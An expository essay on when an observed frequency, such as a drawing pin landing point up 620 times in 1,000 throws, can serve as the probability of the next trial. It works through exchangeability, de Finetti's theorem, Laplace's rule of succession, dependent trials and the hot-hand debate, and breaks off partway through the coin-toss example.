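# Treating a long-run frequency as the probability of the next trial

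## The inference and the terms it needs

People often judge how probable an event is by how frequently it has happened before. If a bus has come late on 30 mornings out of 100, they put the probability of a late bus tomorrow at 0.3. This usually works well enough that people rarely ask why. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about what justifies using a proportion of past mornings as the probability for a future one, and about what kind of probability results.

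Someone throws a drawing pin (thumbtack) 1,000 times, and it lands point up 620 times. Should 0.62 be the probability that it lands point up on the next throw? Each throw is a *trial*, one run of a repeatable procedure, and it succeeds if it yields the outcome of interest, here landing point up. The *observed proportion* of successes is 620 out of 1,000. The thrower wants the *next-trial probability*, the probability that the next trial succeeds given what the thrower knows when that trial starts.

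A die would hide the difficulty, because its probabilities can be worked out before the first roll. As Bernoulli observed in *The Art of Conjecturing*, a die has as many cases as it has faces, and nothing about its shape or weight favours one face over another. The pin can land in two ways, with no such symmetry between them. In *Physical, subjective and analogical probability*, Bowater (2022) describes an experiment of this sort as effectively a black box, using a biased coin as his example. Without some very hard mechanics, the record of past throws is nearly the only evidence available.

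The pin is a stock example in statistics. Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, describes two ways to analyze it. In what he calls the classical analysis, the statistician assumes that the pin has an unknown physical probability of landing a given way, estimates it from the first N throws, and uses the estimate for throw N+1. The Bayesian statistician also assumes this unknown probability, but spreads belief over its possible values and takes an average. Both methods depend on Heckerman's stipulation that the pin and the throwing conditions stay the same throughout.

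### Four steps from the record to the next throw

The inference has four steps, each with its own assumption. The first goes from the observed proportion to a *long-run rate*, the value at which the proportion would settle if the throws went on forever. The two can differ, since a pin with a long-run rate of 0.60 or 0.64 could easily land point up 620 times in 1,000. In fact, any finite run of results is compatible with any long-run rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) raises this point against people who define probability as a limiting frequency. So the thrower has to assume that the record is large enough, and the throws independent enough, for the observed proportion to lie near the long-run rate.

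Even if the long-run rate is 0.62, the rate that matters for the next throw is the one at the time of that throw, which may differ because pins bend. Heckerman gives a more extreme example, a sugar cube tossed repeatedly onto a wet surface, so that its dimensions change slightly with every toss. To apply the long-run rate to the next throw, the thrower must assume a *stable rate*, meaning that the probability of success is the same on every trial, including the next one. The record may show changes during the first 1,000 throws, but it contains no data on later ones.

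The frequency also depends on which throws are counted. Suppose the thrower made 500 of the throws onto a bare table, with 270 successes, and 500 onto felt, with 350. The total is still 620, but the proportion is 0.54 on the table and 0.70 on felt, so if the next throw is onto felt, 0.62 looks like the wrong number. The set of trials from which someone takes a frequency is the *reference class*. Applying that frequency to a particular trial assumes that the trial resembles the members of the class in whatever affects the result. Bernoulli saw the same difficulty with lifespans. Asked in the abstract whether a man of twenty will outlive a man of sixty, he could consider only their ages. But if young Peter is sickly or lives intemperately, old Paul may have excellent reason to expect to live longer.

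This overlaps with the worry about a changing rate, since a bent pin could count either as the same pin with a new rate or as a new kind of trial. But the two problems can occur separately. Even if the rates on the table and on felt never changed, 0.62 would be a poor guide to a throw onto felt.

Suppose that the rate is 0.62, that it is stable, and that the next throw is of the right kind. The number still describes a series of throws. In *The Logic of Chance*, Venn discusses the statement that two in three new-born children fail to reach the age of sixty-three. He points out that it describes the proportion over a long succession of births, and does not mean that exactly twenty children in a batch of thirty will die before that age. The next throw is a single event, which will either land point up or not. Saying that this throw has a probability of 0.62 of landing point up states a *single-case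 probability*, one that belongs to a particular event and not only to a series.

The assumption here is either that particular events have such probabilities, or at least that a person who knows the rate, and nothing more relevant, should be 0.62 confident of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule of the second kind, the Principle of Direct Probability, under which a rational person's probability for an event is x, given that the event's relative frequency in a suitable reference class is x. Applying the rule still requires deciding which reference class is suitable. The rule also needs an exception for people with better information, such as someone who has already glimpsed how the pin landed.

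### Definitions

The next-trial probability is a *conditional probability*, meaning a probability in the light of some piece of information. The usual definition is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than zero.

A fair die shows a one with probability 1/6, but given that it lands on an odd number, the probability of a one is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports that tendency in 350,757 coin flips. The probability of heads given that the coin starts heads up is therefore a little more than one half, even for a coin that lands heads half the time overall.

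*Independence* means that, once the rate is given, learning the results of some trials does not change the probability of success on another. If a red die and a blue die are rolled separately, a six on the red die leaves the probability of a six on the blue die at 1/6.

The inference depends on the proviso that the throws are independent for a given rate. Suppose half the pins in a box have a rate of 0.5 and half a rate of 0.7, and you draw one without knowing which sort it is. The probability that its first throw succeeds is 0.60. After one success, the pin is more likely to be one of the 0.7 sort, so the probability of success on the next throw rises to about 0.617. The first throw doesn't affect the second, but its result is evidence about which sort of pin you drew. Someone who already knew the pin's rate would learn nothing from the first throw about the second. If the throws were independent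 without the proviso, records would be useless, because even 1,000 results would leave the probability for the next throw unchanged. Heckerman reports that Bayesian and classical statisticians agree that the throws are independent for a given value of the physical probability.

Trials have an *identical distribution* when each has the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities, as with rolls of ten dice from one accurate mould. A thrown pin has only two outcomes, so the probability of one determines the probability of the other. A stable rate is an identical distribution that extends to the next trial, as with a steel pin hard enough to stay unmarked through 1,001 throws.

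Statisticians rely heavily on the condition that trials are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. Theorems known as laws of large numbers show that, under suitable conditions, the proportion of successes almost certainly approaches the underlying probability as trials accumulate. These conditions typically include that the trials are i.i.d. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, the truth of the i.i.d. condition "cannot be known, and must merely be postulated".

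A *stationary process* is a series whose probabilities, including the probabilities of patterns, do not depend on when one starts looking. For example, a pin's results might alternate strictly between up and down, with a fair coin flip setting the first result. The probability of "up, then down" is one half at every point in the series. The series also has a stable rate of one half, yet each result determines the next.

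### Independence without a stable rate, and the reverse

Put a pin in a lidded box, and let one shake of the box count as a throw.

In one version every shake is vigorous, but after 500 throws somebody swaps the pin, whose rate is 0.50, for one whose rate is 0.74. No throw influences any other, so independence holds, but the rate is not stable. The expected number of successes in the first 1,000 throws is 250 plus 370, or 620, and the probability of success on throw 1,001 is 0.74.

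In the other version, the same pin stays in the box throughout, and a vigorous shake lands it point up with probability 0.62. The first shake is vigorous, but half of the later shakes, at random, are too feeble to dislodge the pin. Judged before the first shake, every throw has the same probability of success, because a feeble shake leaves the pin in a position that also had a 0.62 probability of being point up. The rate is therefore stable, and the expected number of successes is again 620. But the throws are not independent. The next throw succeeds with probability 0.81 (one half, plus half of 0.62) if the pin is now point up, and 0.31 if it is now point down.

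Either box could produce the record of 620 in 1,000, but 0.62 is not the right probability for the next trial in either case for someone who knows the set-up and can see the last result. Someone with only the total cannot tell the boxes from each other or from an ordinary pin on an ordinary table. Knowing the order of the results would help a good deal in distinguishing them.

The second box also shows that independence matters for two reasons. Without it, 1,000 throws carry less information about the long-run rate than 1,000 independent throws would, because many of them just repeat the previous result. And even someone who knew the long-run rate exactly would have to look at the latest result before assigning a probability to the next one.

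A stable rate does not guarantee a stationary process either. Suppose the first 500 shakes of the second box are all vigorous and the feeble ones begin only afterwards. Every throw still succeeds with probability 0.62. But the probability of two successes in a row rises from about 0.38 (0.62 × 0.62) to about 0.50 (0.62 × 0.81), so the probability of a pattern depends on where it falls in the series.

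### Where the question comes from

Bernoulli posed the problem in a book published in 1713, after his death. He wrote that the inventors of games of chance had arranged for players to know the number of cases, but that no mortal could count the diseases that might kill a man. He proposed learning the numbers from results "many times observed in similar situations". If 200 out of 300 people of the same age and body type as a certain Titius had died within ten years, one could safely enough conclude that Titius had twice as many cases for dying in that time as for surviving it. To the objection that new diseases keep appearing, he replied that people should then make new observations, as they would if the tokens in an urn changed. Venn, whose book first came out in 1866, based probability on series that combine "individual irregularity with aggregate regularity", and he warned that the regularity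 does not last for ever. The average length of life in England, for example, had been decidedly shorter a century before. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a 1940 address, von Mises defined probability as a limiting frequency in an endless random sequence and denied that a single event has a probability. On his view, we may learn something about a population from Bernoulli's 300 people, but Titius alone has no probability of dying within ten years.

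Writers who accept a number for the single throw interpret it in different ways. On the physical interpretation, 0.62 measures a feature of the pin and the way it is thrown, which exists whatever anyone believes. On Bowater's analogical interpretation, 0.62 comes from likening the next throw to an event whose possible outcomes are equally likely by physical symmetry, such as a draw from an urn in which 620 of the 1,000 balls are white. On the subjective interpretation, 0.62 is a person's degree of belief that the pin will land point up, which can often be measured by the bets that person would accept.

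Zabell (1989) describes the unknown probability of success as a limiting frequency, a propensity or an objective chance, and many philosophers would count all of these as physical. Bowater uses "physical probability" in a much narrower sense, for the share of favourable outcomes among outcomes that people judge equally likely because of physical symmetry. *Symmetry probability* is a less ambiguous name for this. He also counts analogical probabilities as subjective, so his objection to the subjective answer is mostly about how a person should arrive at the number.

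## The next trial as a random draw from the past ones

Bowater considers a black-box experiment, such as tossing a biased coin, after a million trials. Suppose someone writes each result on a slip of paper and puts the slips in a bowl. If 620,000 slips record a success, the probability of drawing a success at random is 0.62. This is a symmetry probability, because every slip is equally likely to be drawn. Bowater suggests that the next trial may sometimes be similar enough to such a draw that its probability of success is also about 0.62.

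He assumes that the trials are independent, that the rate of success does not change over time, and that the observed proportion is close to the long-run rate. He calls the third assumption controversial because he sees no purely objective way to infer a long-run rate from a finite record. He expects all three to be very debatable in any particular case, so he classes the resulting probability as analogical.

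The lidded boxes show why he needs the first two assumptions. If the shakes are feeble, the next result is more like the last slip than a randomly drawn one, and if the pins have been swapped, only the slips from after the swap are any guide. The third assumption rules out bad luck, since even a million trials that meet the first two could leave an unrepresentative set of slips in the bowl.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the argument still needs a reason to treat the next trial as a random draw from the past ones, because the next trial hasn't happened yet and so isn't among them.

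### Putting the next trial in the bowl

Suppose someone throws the pin 1,001 times while you are out of the room and tells you only that it landed point up 621 times. If you have no reason to think the successes came in any particular pattern, the last throw is as likely as any other to be one of the 621, so the probability that it landed point up is 621/1,001. By the same reasoning, if s of n + 1 trials succeed, the last one succeeds with probability s/(n + 1). For example, two successes in three trials can come in three orders, two of which end in a success.

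This works only under *exchangeability*, which means that you judge every ordering of the same results equally probable. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of seven coin tosses. A person who judges them exchangeable gives HHTTHTH the same probability as HTHHTHT, or any other sequence with four heads and three tails, but someone who thinks the coin is wearing out and coming to favour heads would not. The throws in the box with feeble shakes aren't exchangeable either, because four throws that go up, up, down, down have a probability of about 0.066, against 0.007 for up, down, up, down.

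Trials don't have to be alike to be exchangeable. Dawid points out that students differ in ability, yet someone who cannot tell the strong ones from the weak ones may reasonably treat their exam results as exchangeable. That person can no longer do so after learning that one student is particularly bright. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, treat exchangeability as an expression of someone's information, not a physical property of the series. Rougier (2015), in *Exchangeability, the ‘Histogram Theorem’, and population inference*, goes a little further and says it can be a deliberate choice to ignore everything except the results in the sample.

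Under exchangeability, the next trial is exactly like a random draw, but from all 1,001 slips, including the unseen one. The forecaster has seen the first 1,000 results but does not know the total number of successes, which will be 620 if the next throw fails and 621 if it succeeds. The probability of success on the next throw need not lie between 620/1,001 and 621/1,001, because those fractions apply to someone who knows the total but has not seen the order.

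An urn with one red ball and one black ball shows the difference. If someone draws both balls, one after the other, the two possible orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable and each has a probability of 1/2 of being red. But if the first ball is red, the second must be black.

The forecast therefore depends on how probable the two possible totals seemed before the trials began, which the first n results do not tell us. Suppose a pin has landed point up three times out of three. A fourth success would make the total four out of four, which can happen in only one order. A failure would make it three out of four, which can happen in four orders, only one of which has the failure last. So four successes in a row get the whole probability of their total, while three successes followed by a failure get a quarter of theirs. If the two totals seemed equally probable beforehand,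 the odds of a fourth success are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8.

For k successes in n trials, the same count of orderings gives

odds of success on the next trial = [(k + 1) / (n − k + 1)] × [P(k + 1 successes in n + 1 trials) / P(k successes in n + 1 trials)].

The first factor comes from the record, and the second from the person's opinions before seeing it. For 620 successes in 1,000 throws, the first factor is 621/381. If the person had thought totals of 620 and 621 successes in 1,001 throws equally probable, the second factor is 1, and the probability of success on the next throw is 621/1,002, or about 0.6198. To arrive at exactly 0.62, the person must have thought a total of 621 about 0.1% more probable than 620.

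Hardly anyone has opinions that fine, and Rougier worked out how much they affect the forecast. His theorem concerns an unsampled member of a population, but it applies equally to an unseen throw. If neither total seemed more than 1.2 times as probable as the other, the forecast that assumes equal probabilities is off by at most 10 percentage points. For the pin's record, the largest possible error is about 4.4 points. The approximation fails in an extreme case that Rougier credits to Michael Goldstein. Someone who is sure that all the trials will have the same result, but not which result, will be certain of a fourth success after three successes in three trials.

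### De Finetti's theorem

A pin has no scheduled last throw, so it is natural to judge the throws exchangeable however long the series turns out to be. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that only degrees of belief exist, worked out in the 1930s what this judgement commits a person to. First, the person must be certain that the observed proportion will settle at some long-run rate. Second, the person's probabilities must take this form:

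P(k successes in n trials) = ∫₀¹ C(n, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ π(θ) dθ

Here θ is a possible value of the long-run rate, and C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k successes can occur in n trials. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability θ, the probability of k successes is C(n, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The integral averages this probability over all the rates, weighted by the density π(θ), which describes how probable the person thinks each rate is. As *Probability and Statistical Inference* explains, someone who knew the rate would put all the weight on it, and the formula would reduce to the ordinary one for independent trials.

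The pins in the mixed box have only two possible rates, 0.5 and 0.7, so a sum replaces the integral. The probability that a pin from this box lands point up twice in two throws is half of 0.25 plus half of 0.49, or 0.37.

A person who judges the throws exchangeable assigns them the same probabilities as someone who believes that the pin was drawn at random from a box of pins with different rates, and that its throws are independent, with a fixed rate for that pin. The box doesn't have to exist. Fortini and Petrone make this point about an urn of unknown composition. The composition is fixed and wasn't picked at random, and the average over possible compositions describes only what the observer doesn't know.

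Two of Bowater's assumptions, that trials are independent at a given rate and that the rate stays the same, follow from this one judgement about orderings, at least as features of the person's own probabilities. Fortini and Petrone add a result that bears on his third assumption. With probability one, the forecast for the next trial and the observed proportion converge to the same limit. De Finetti used this to explain why forecasting with the observed proportion, as frequentists do, is "permissible" when the record is long. Working out how long the record must be takes a separate calculation of error margins.

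The order of the results matters here, as well as the existence of a long-run rate. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, note that the proportion is guaranteed to settle if the process is stationary. The strictly alternating pin meets that condition, yet its long-run rate of one half is the wrong forecast for anyone who knows the pattern and has seen the last result.

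Wagenmakers and colleagues also write that the theorem solves Hume's problem of induction, the problem of why the future should resemble the past. That claim seems too strong. Someone who judges throw 1,001 exchangeable with the first 1,000 has already decided that nothing is special about it. A thrower who suspects somebody bent the pin overnight can refuse to make that judgement without contradicting themselves, and then the theorem does not apply.

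The theorem also assumes an endless series of trials, and it can fail for a series that has to end. If two balls, one red and one black, are drawn without replacement, each mixed order has probability one half and two balls of the same colour have probability zero. No average over independent draws gives those probabilities. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Diaconis and Freedman showed that the failure is slight when the trials are a small part of a much longer exchangeable series. Any finite exchangeable series of successes and failures is equivalent to drawing balls without replacement from an urn whose composition may be unknown. Drawing a few balls from a very large urn hardly changes what is left, so it is almost the same as drawing with replacement. If m trials are the start of an exchangeable series of N, some average over independent trials matches the probability of every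 event to within 4m/N. For 1,001 throws of a pin that could survive a million, the discrepancy is at most about 0.004.

### Laplace's rule of succession

De Finetti's formula does not specify the density π(θ), so a person has to choose one to get a numerical probability. In 1774 Laplace chose the uniform density, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable.

With that choice, the probability of a particular sequence of k successes and n − k failures is

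∫₀¹ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

The same sequence followed by one more success has k + 1 successes in n + 1 trials, so its probability is (k + 1)! (n − k)! / (n + 2)!. The next-trial probability is the second quantity divided by the first:

P(success on the next trial | k successes in n trials) = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the *rule of succession*. It matches the answer from equally probable totals because a uniform density over rates makes every total from 0 to n equally probable. The probability of a total k is the probability of one sequence with that total multiplied by the number of orderings, which gives 1/(n + 1) whatever k is.

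For 620 successes in 1,000 throws, the rule gives 621/1,002, or 0.6198, which is practically the same as the observed proportion of 0.62. For three successes in three throws, it gives 4/5, although the observed proportion is 1. Few people would bet on a fourth success as if it were certain, so the rule seems more sensible than the observed proportion when the record is short.

The rule seems less sensible when every trial so far has succeeded. After n successes in n trials, the probability that the next z trials all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + z + 1). After three successes, for example, the probability that the next four throws all succeed is only 1/2. In general, after n successes in a row, the probability of n + 1 more is 1/2, and the probability that every future trial succeeds is zero. The statistician Harold Jeffreys objected in 1939 that such low confidence "does not correspond to my state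 of belief or anybody else's".

Wagenmakers and colleagues trace a remedy to the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane, who in 1932 gave some separate probability to the hypothesis that the trials never fail. Suppose this hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/2, and the other half is spread uniformly over all the rates. Three successes in three trials raise the probability of the hypothesis to 4/5. If it is true, the next trial is certain to succeed, and if not, Laplace's rule gives 4/5. The probability that the next trial succeeds is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.96. A single failure eliminates the hypothesis and leaves Laplace's answer, so the two approaches agree for 620 out of 1,000.

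Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives his probability that the sun will rise tomorrow as 1,826,214/1,826,215, based on about 5,000 years of daily sunrises. Critics called this absurd and ignored his accompanying explanation. According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, Laplace recognized that the rule does not suit cases where background knowledge makes a universal law plausible. Applying the rule to human survival is harder to defend. If each year of life counts as a success, a ten-year-old has a probability of 11/12 of living another year, and a man of 80 has a probability of 81/82. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are wrong because people already know a good deal about ageing, and one person's successive years are not exchangeable trials.

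### Learning from independent trials

Bowater's first assumption has to mean independence given the rate, since fully independent trials would make the record useless. In Dawid's coin example, a person might give heads a probability of about 0.5 before any tosses. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, the person would probably move closer to 0.75 (the rule of succession gives 76/102, or 0.745). But if the person had treated the tosses as fully independent, the forecast would have stayed at 0.5. Fortini and Petrone describe such independence as "expressing no learning".

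When the rate θ is unknown, a person's probabilities for the trials are not independent, and de Finetti's formula gives the size of the dependence. The probability that two trials both succeed is the average of θ², and the probability that a given trial succeeds is the average of θ. If the trials were independent, the first probability would equal the square of the second. It exceeds that square by the variance of θ, which measures how spread out the person's beliefs about the rate are.

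In the box of mixed pins, the variance of the rate is 0.37 − 0.36 = 0.01, and one success moves the forecast only from 0.60 to about 0.617. Under the uniform density, the variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and one success moves the forecast from 1/2 to 2/3. If someone is certain of the rate, the variance is zero and a success does not change their forecast.

A variance is never negative, so in a series that can go on indefinitely, a success never makes the next success less probable. The red and black balls were an exception only because the urn was empty after two draws.

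A person who is certain that the pin's rate is 0.5 must think a total of 621 successes in 1,001 throws less probable than 620, by a factor of 381/621. In the odds formula, this factor exactly cancels the 621/381 that comes from the record, so the forecast stays at even odds. In practice, hardly anyone would insist on 0.5 after 620 successes in 1,000, and a person who gives it up at that point was probably never certain of it.

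### An urn that makes its own long-run rate

Dawid describes an urn that starts with one red ball and one green ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another of the same colour, and repeats this. He uses the urn to model Karl, a student who repeatedly takes the same exam. Each pass makes Karl more confident and more likely to pass next time, and each failure does the opposite.

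Although the draws physically affect one another, their order doesn't change the probability of a sequence. The probability of red, red, green is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The probability of green, red, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, and red, green, red has the same probability. This holds for longer sequences too, so the draws are exchangeable.

By de Finetti's theorem, the proportion of red draws must converge to a limit, which for this urn is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Early draws have the most influence, because one extra ball changes a small urn much more than a large one. If the first three balls are red, which happens a quarter of the time, the urn then holds four red balls and one green, and the long-run proportion of red will on average be 0.8. Another urn that started with the same two balls may end up with a proportion of 0.1. Chance explains all of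 the difference between such urns, though someone comparing them might look for another cause. Dawid quotes Cane making the same remark about clones.

After k red draws out of n, the urn holds k + 1 red balls among n + 2, so the probability that the next ball is red is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. Every sequence of colours has the same probability as the corresponding sequence of throws of a pin whose fixed rate is unknown and uniformly distributed. An observer who sees only the results therefore cannot tell the urn from the pin, however long the record.

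Fortini and Petrone note that this scheme, the Pólya urn, began as a model of contagion and that Bayesian statisticians use it to describe how a person's information grows. In the Bayesian use, the starting balls stand for the person's initial opinion. An urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour represents someone fairly confident that the rate is near one half. The table compares this person with three others, and all four judge the trials exchangeable.

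| Opinion before the first trial | Forecast after 3 successes in 3 | Forecast after 620 successes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally probable (Laplace; urn with one ball of each colour) | 0.80 | 0.620 |
| Even chance that trials never fail, otherwise as Laplace (Haldane) | 0.96 | 0.620 |
| Rate probably near one half (urn with 50 balls of each colour) | 0.51 | 0.609 |
| Rate certainly one half | 0.50 | 0.500 |

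The long record brings the first three people's opinions close together but has no effect on the fourth person's. Bowater's random draw from past results is therefore a good approximation after a long record for people whose initial opinions let them learn enough from it. After only three trials, it is a poor approximation for almost anybody.

The urn example also leaves it unclear which number should be called the probability. Dawid thinks it useless to speculate about the unknown long-run rate before the first draw, and the sensible answer at that point is 1/2, because one of the two balls is red. The choice makes no difference for betting, since the average of the possible long-run rates is also 1/2, and at every later stage that average equals the share of red balls in the urn. But the choice can matter to someone with later information. A person who learned that the proportion had settled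 at 0.9 would be right to be 0.9 confident that the first ball was red, even though the urn held one red ball and one green when it was drawn.

Anyone can look inside an urn and count the balls. There is nothing like this to count for Karl, and Dawid concludes that the corresponding fraction for him is only a feature of one person's view of the world, with limited relevance for anyone else.

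## Independence between trials

The Pólya urn is unusual because its draws affect one another, yet their order doesn't help in forecasting. In most dependent series the order matters a great deal, as it did in the box with feeble shakes. A more extreme version of that box shows how much ignoring the order can hurt both forecasts of the next trial and estimates of the long-run rate.

### A chain with a long-run rate of 0.62

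Suppose that four out of five shakes of the lidded box are too weak to dislodge the pin, and the rest land it point up with probability 0.62. If the pin is now point up, the next trial gives point up with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.62, or 0.924. If it is now point down, that probability is 0.2 × 0.62, or 0.124. A series like this, in which only the latest result affects the next-trial probability, is a simple *Markov chain*.

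Suppose the probability of success is 0.924 after a success and 0.124 after a failure. The long-run success rate r stays the same from one trial to the next, so r = 0.924r + 0.124(1 − r), which gives r = 0.62. This rate is correct for the series as a whole, but for someone who has seen the last result, the probability of success on the next trial is always either 0.924 or 0.124. Successes come in runs of about 13 on average, and failures in runs of about 8.

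One way to measure how much ignoring dependence between trials worsens forecasts is to count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and average the squared difference between forecast and result. A person who always forecasts 0.62 has an average squared error of 0.236, compared with 0.085 for a person who switches between 0.924 and 0.124.

The long-run rate is a better forecast for trials further ahead. After a success, the probability of success m trials later is 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.8ᵐ, which is 0.66 for the tenth trial and 0.624 for the twentieth. The long-run rate is also the right forecast for someone who knows it but has seen none of the recent results.

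The strictly alternating pin is the extreme case. Any record with an even number of trials gives its exact long-run rate of 1/2, but that rate is useless for predicting the next trial to anyone who knows the pattern and has seen the last result.

### How many independent trials a record is worth

If n trials are independent and have rate r, the variance of the observed proportion is r(1 − r)/n. If the trials are dependent, the variance also depends on the correlations between them. In the chain, the correlation between neighbouring results is 0.924 − 0.124, or 0.8. Between results k trials apart it is 0.8ᵏ, because the earlier result affects the later one only if every shake in between was feeble.

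Each trial has correlated neighbours on both sides, so in a long record the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + 2(0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 1 + 2 × 4 = 9.

If the correlation between neighbouring results is ρ and it fades geometrically in this way, the general formula is

variance of the proportion ≈ [r(1 − r)/n] × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.8, the last factor is 1.8/0.2, which is again 9. The 1,000 trials therefore give about as precise an estimate of the long-run rate as 1,000/9, or 111, independent trials would. Statisticians call this number the *effective sample size*. The standard deviation of the proportion is 0.046 for the chain, compared with 0.015 for 1,000 independent trials.

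About 200 of the 1,000 shakes are vigorous and produce real throws, and the other results are copies of those throws. If every throw appeared exactly five times, the record would be equivalent to 200 independent trials. But some throws appear once and others 15 times, so the proportion gives some of them far more weight than others. This uneven weighting reduces the equivalent number of independent trials from 200 to 111.

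A negative correlation has the opposite effect. For the alternating pin, ρ is −1 and the factor is zero, consistent with its proportion hardly varying. So a record of dependent trials can give a more accurate estimate of the long-run rate than a record of independent trials would, even though that rate is a worse guide to the next trial.

### Von Mises's condition

Von Mises wanted to define probabilities as limiting frequencies, so he could not start from the usual definition of independence, which already uses probabilities. Instead, he required that the limiting frequency in a sequence of results stay the same in any subsequence selected by a rule fixed in advance. The rule may use a trial's position and the results before it, but not the trial's own result. Von Mises compared this requirement to the impossibility of a successful gambling system.

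The alternating pin fails the condition because a rule that selects every other trial gets only successes or only failures. The chain also fails, because a gambler who bets only on trials that follow a success will see a frequency of 0.924.

If a sequence meets the condition, no such system for choosing when to bet changes the frequency of success, so someone who knows the limiting frequency has no use for the earlier results. This is close to what the pin thrower wants from independence, although von Mises would not have called that frequency a probability of the next throw.

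Critics objected that some rule always selects only successes. If the successes in a sequence fall on trials 2, 3, 7, 11 and so on, then "select trials 2, 3, 7, 11 and so on" is a list of positions with no reference to results, and the frequency of success on the selected trials is 1. Every sequence with infinitely many successes has such a list, so if all lists count as rules, the condition rules out every sequence with a long-run rate strictly between 0 and 1.

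The natural reply is that nobody could have written the list in advance. Abraham Wald made this precise in 1937 by showing that, for any countable collection of rules (one that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some sequences keep the same limiting frequency under every rule. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed using the rules that a computer program could carry out, of which there are only countably many. When trials are independent and have a stable rate, each of these rules has zero probability of changing the limiting frequency, and countably many zeros add up to zero. So almost every sequence of independent trials meets Church's version of the condition. This argument uses the ordinary theory of probability, but only to show that some sequences satisfy the definition.

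Jean Ville found a different problem in 1939. For any countable collection of rules, he could construct a sequence that passes them all and has a limiting frequency of 1/2, but in which the proportion of successes never drops below 1/2. In independent tosses of a fair coin, the proportion would fall below 1/2 repeatedly. Later definitions exclude such sequences by setting stricter requirements. Under the definition V'yugin (2014) uses for a fair coin in *On Stability Property of Probability Laws with Respect to Small Violations*, a sequence is random if no program can describe its first n results in much less than n binary digits. Every such sequence obeys the main laws of probability. But Khrennikov (2014) reports in *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)* that after a century of attempts, there is still no generally accepted definition of randomness.

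A more practical difficulty for the pin thrower is that the condition concerns an endless sequence, so any 1,000 results could be the start of one that meets it.

### Testing a record for dependence

A statistician can check whether the order of results in a finite record would be surprising if the trials were independent. One standard method is to count *runs*, which are unbroken stretches of the same result. If 620 successes and 380 failures come in a random order, the expected number of runs is 1 + 2 × 620 × 380/1,000, or about 472, with a standard deviation of about 15. The chain would produce only about 95 runs, so a runs test would clearly detect the dependence.

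Another method is to calculate the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between each result and the one a fixed number of places later. In 1,000 independent trials, the autocorrelation between neighbouring results should be within a few hundredths of zero, whereas in the chain it is about 0.8.

A permutation test uses a chosen measure of streakiness to check whether the real record is unusually streaky compared with many random reorderings of it. This works because independent trials with a stable rate are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same results is equally likely. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, prove that only permutation tests have exactly the chosen rate of false alarms whatever the probability of success.

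Passing a test for independence can be weak evidence that trials are independent, especially when the record is short. Suppose the probability of success is 0.538 after a success and 0.462 after a failure. By Ritzwoller and Romano's approximation, a permutation test on 100 trials with a 5% false-alarm rate has only about a 19% chance of detecting this dependence.

A longer record does not help if the test cannot detect the kind of pattern in it. Suppose the results come in groups of three. A fair coin decides each of the first two, and the third is a success exactly when the first two differ. Any two results in this series are independent, so the true autocorrelation is zero at every distance. The number of runs also has the same mean and variance as for a fair coin. But anyone who knows the pattern can predict every third result with certainty from the previous two.

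Passing a permutation test also does not show that the trials have no influence on each other. Draws from a Pólya urn influence each other, but they are exchangeable, so the test treats them just like independent trials.

### The hot hand in basketball

Many basketball players, coaches and fans believe that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. If they are right about this "hot hand", a player's overall shooting percentage is the wrong probability for a shot that follows a streak.

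In *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested the belief that players shoot better after a run of hits. In their controlled experiment, 26 players from Cornell University's men's and women's teams took about 100 shots each, from distances chosen so that each player would make roughly half. On average, the players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and the researchers concluded that belief in the hot hand was "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".

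Most researchers accepted this for about three decades. Then Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, identified a bias in the calculation. Their simplest example is a fair coin tossed three times. Someone records each toss that immediately follows a head and calculates the proportion of recorded tosses that are heads. Two of the eight equally likely sequences, TTT and TTH, leave nothing to record. The other six are as follows.

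| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Proportion of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average of the six proportions is 2.5/6, or 5/12, although the coin is fair and its tosses are independent. Counting individual tosses gives the expected 1/2, since four of the eight recorded tosses are heads. The average of the proportions is lower because it gives HHH, which has two recorded heads, the same weight as HTT, which has one recorded tail.

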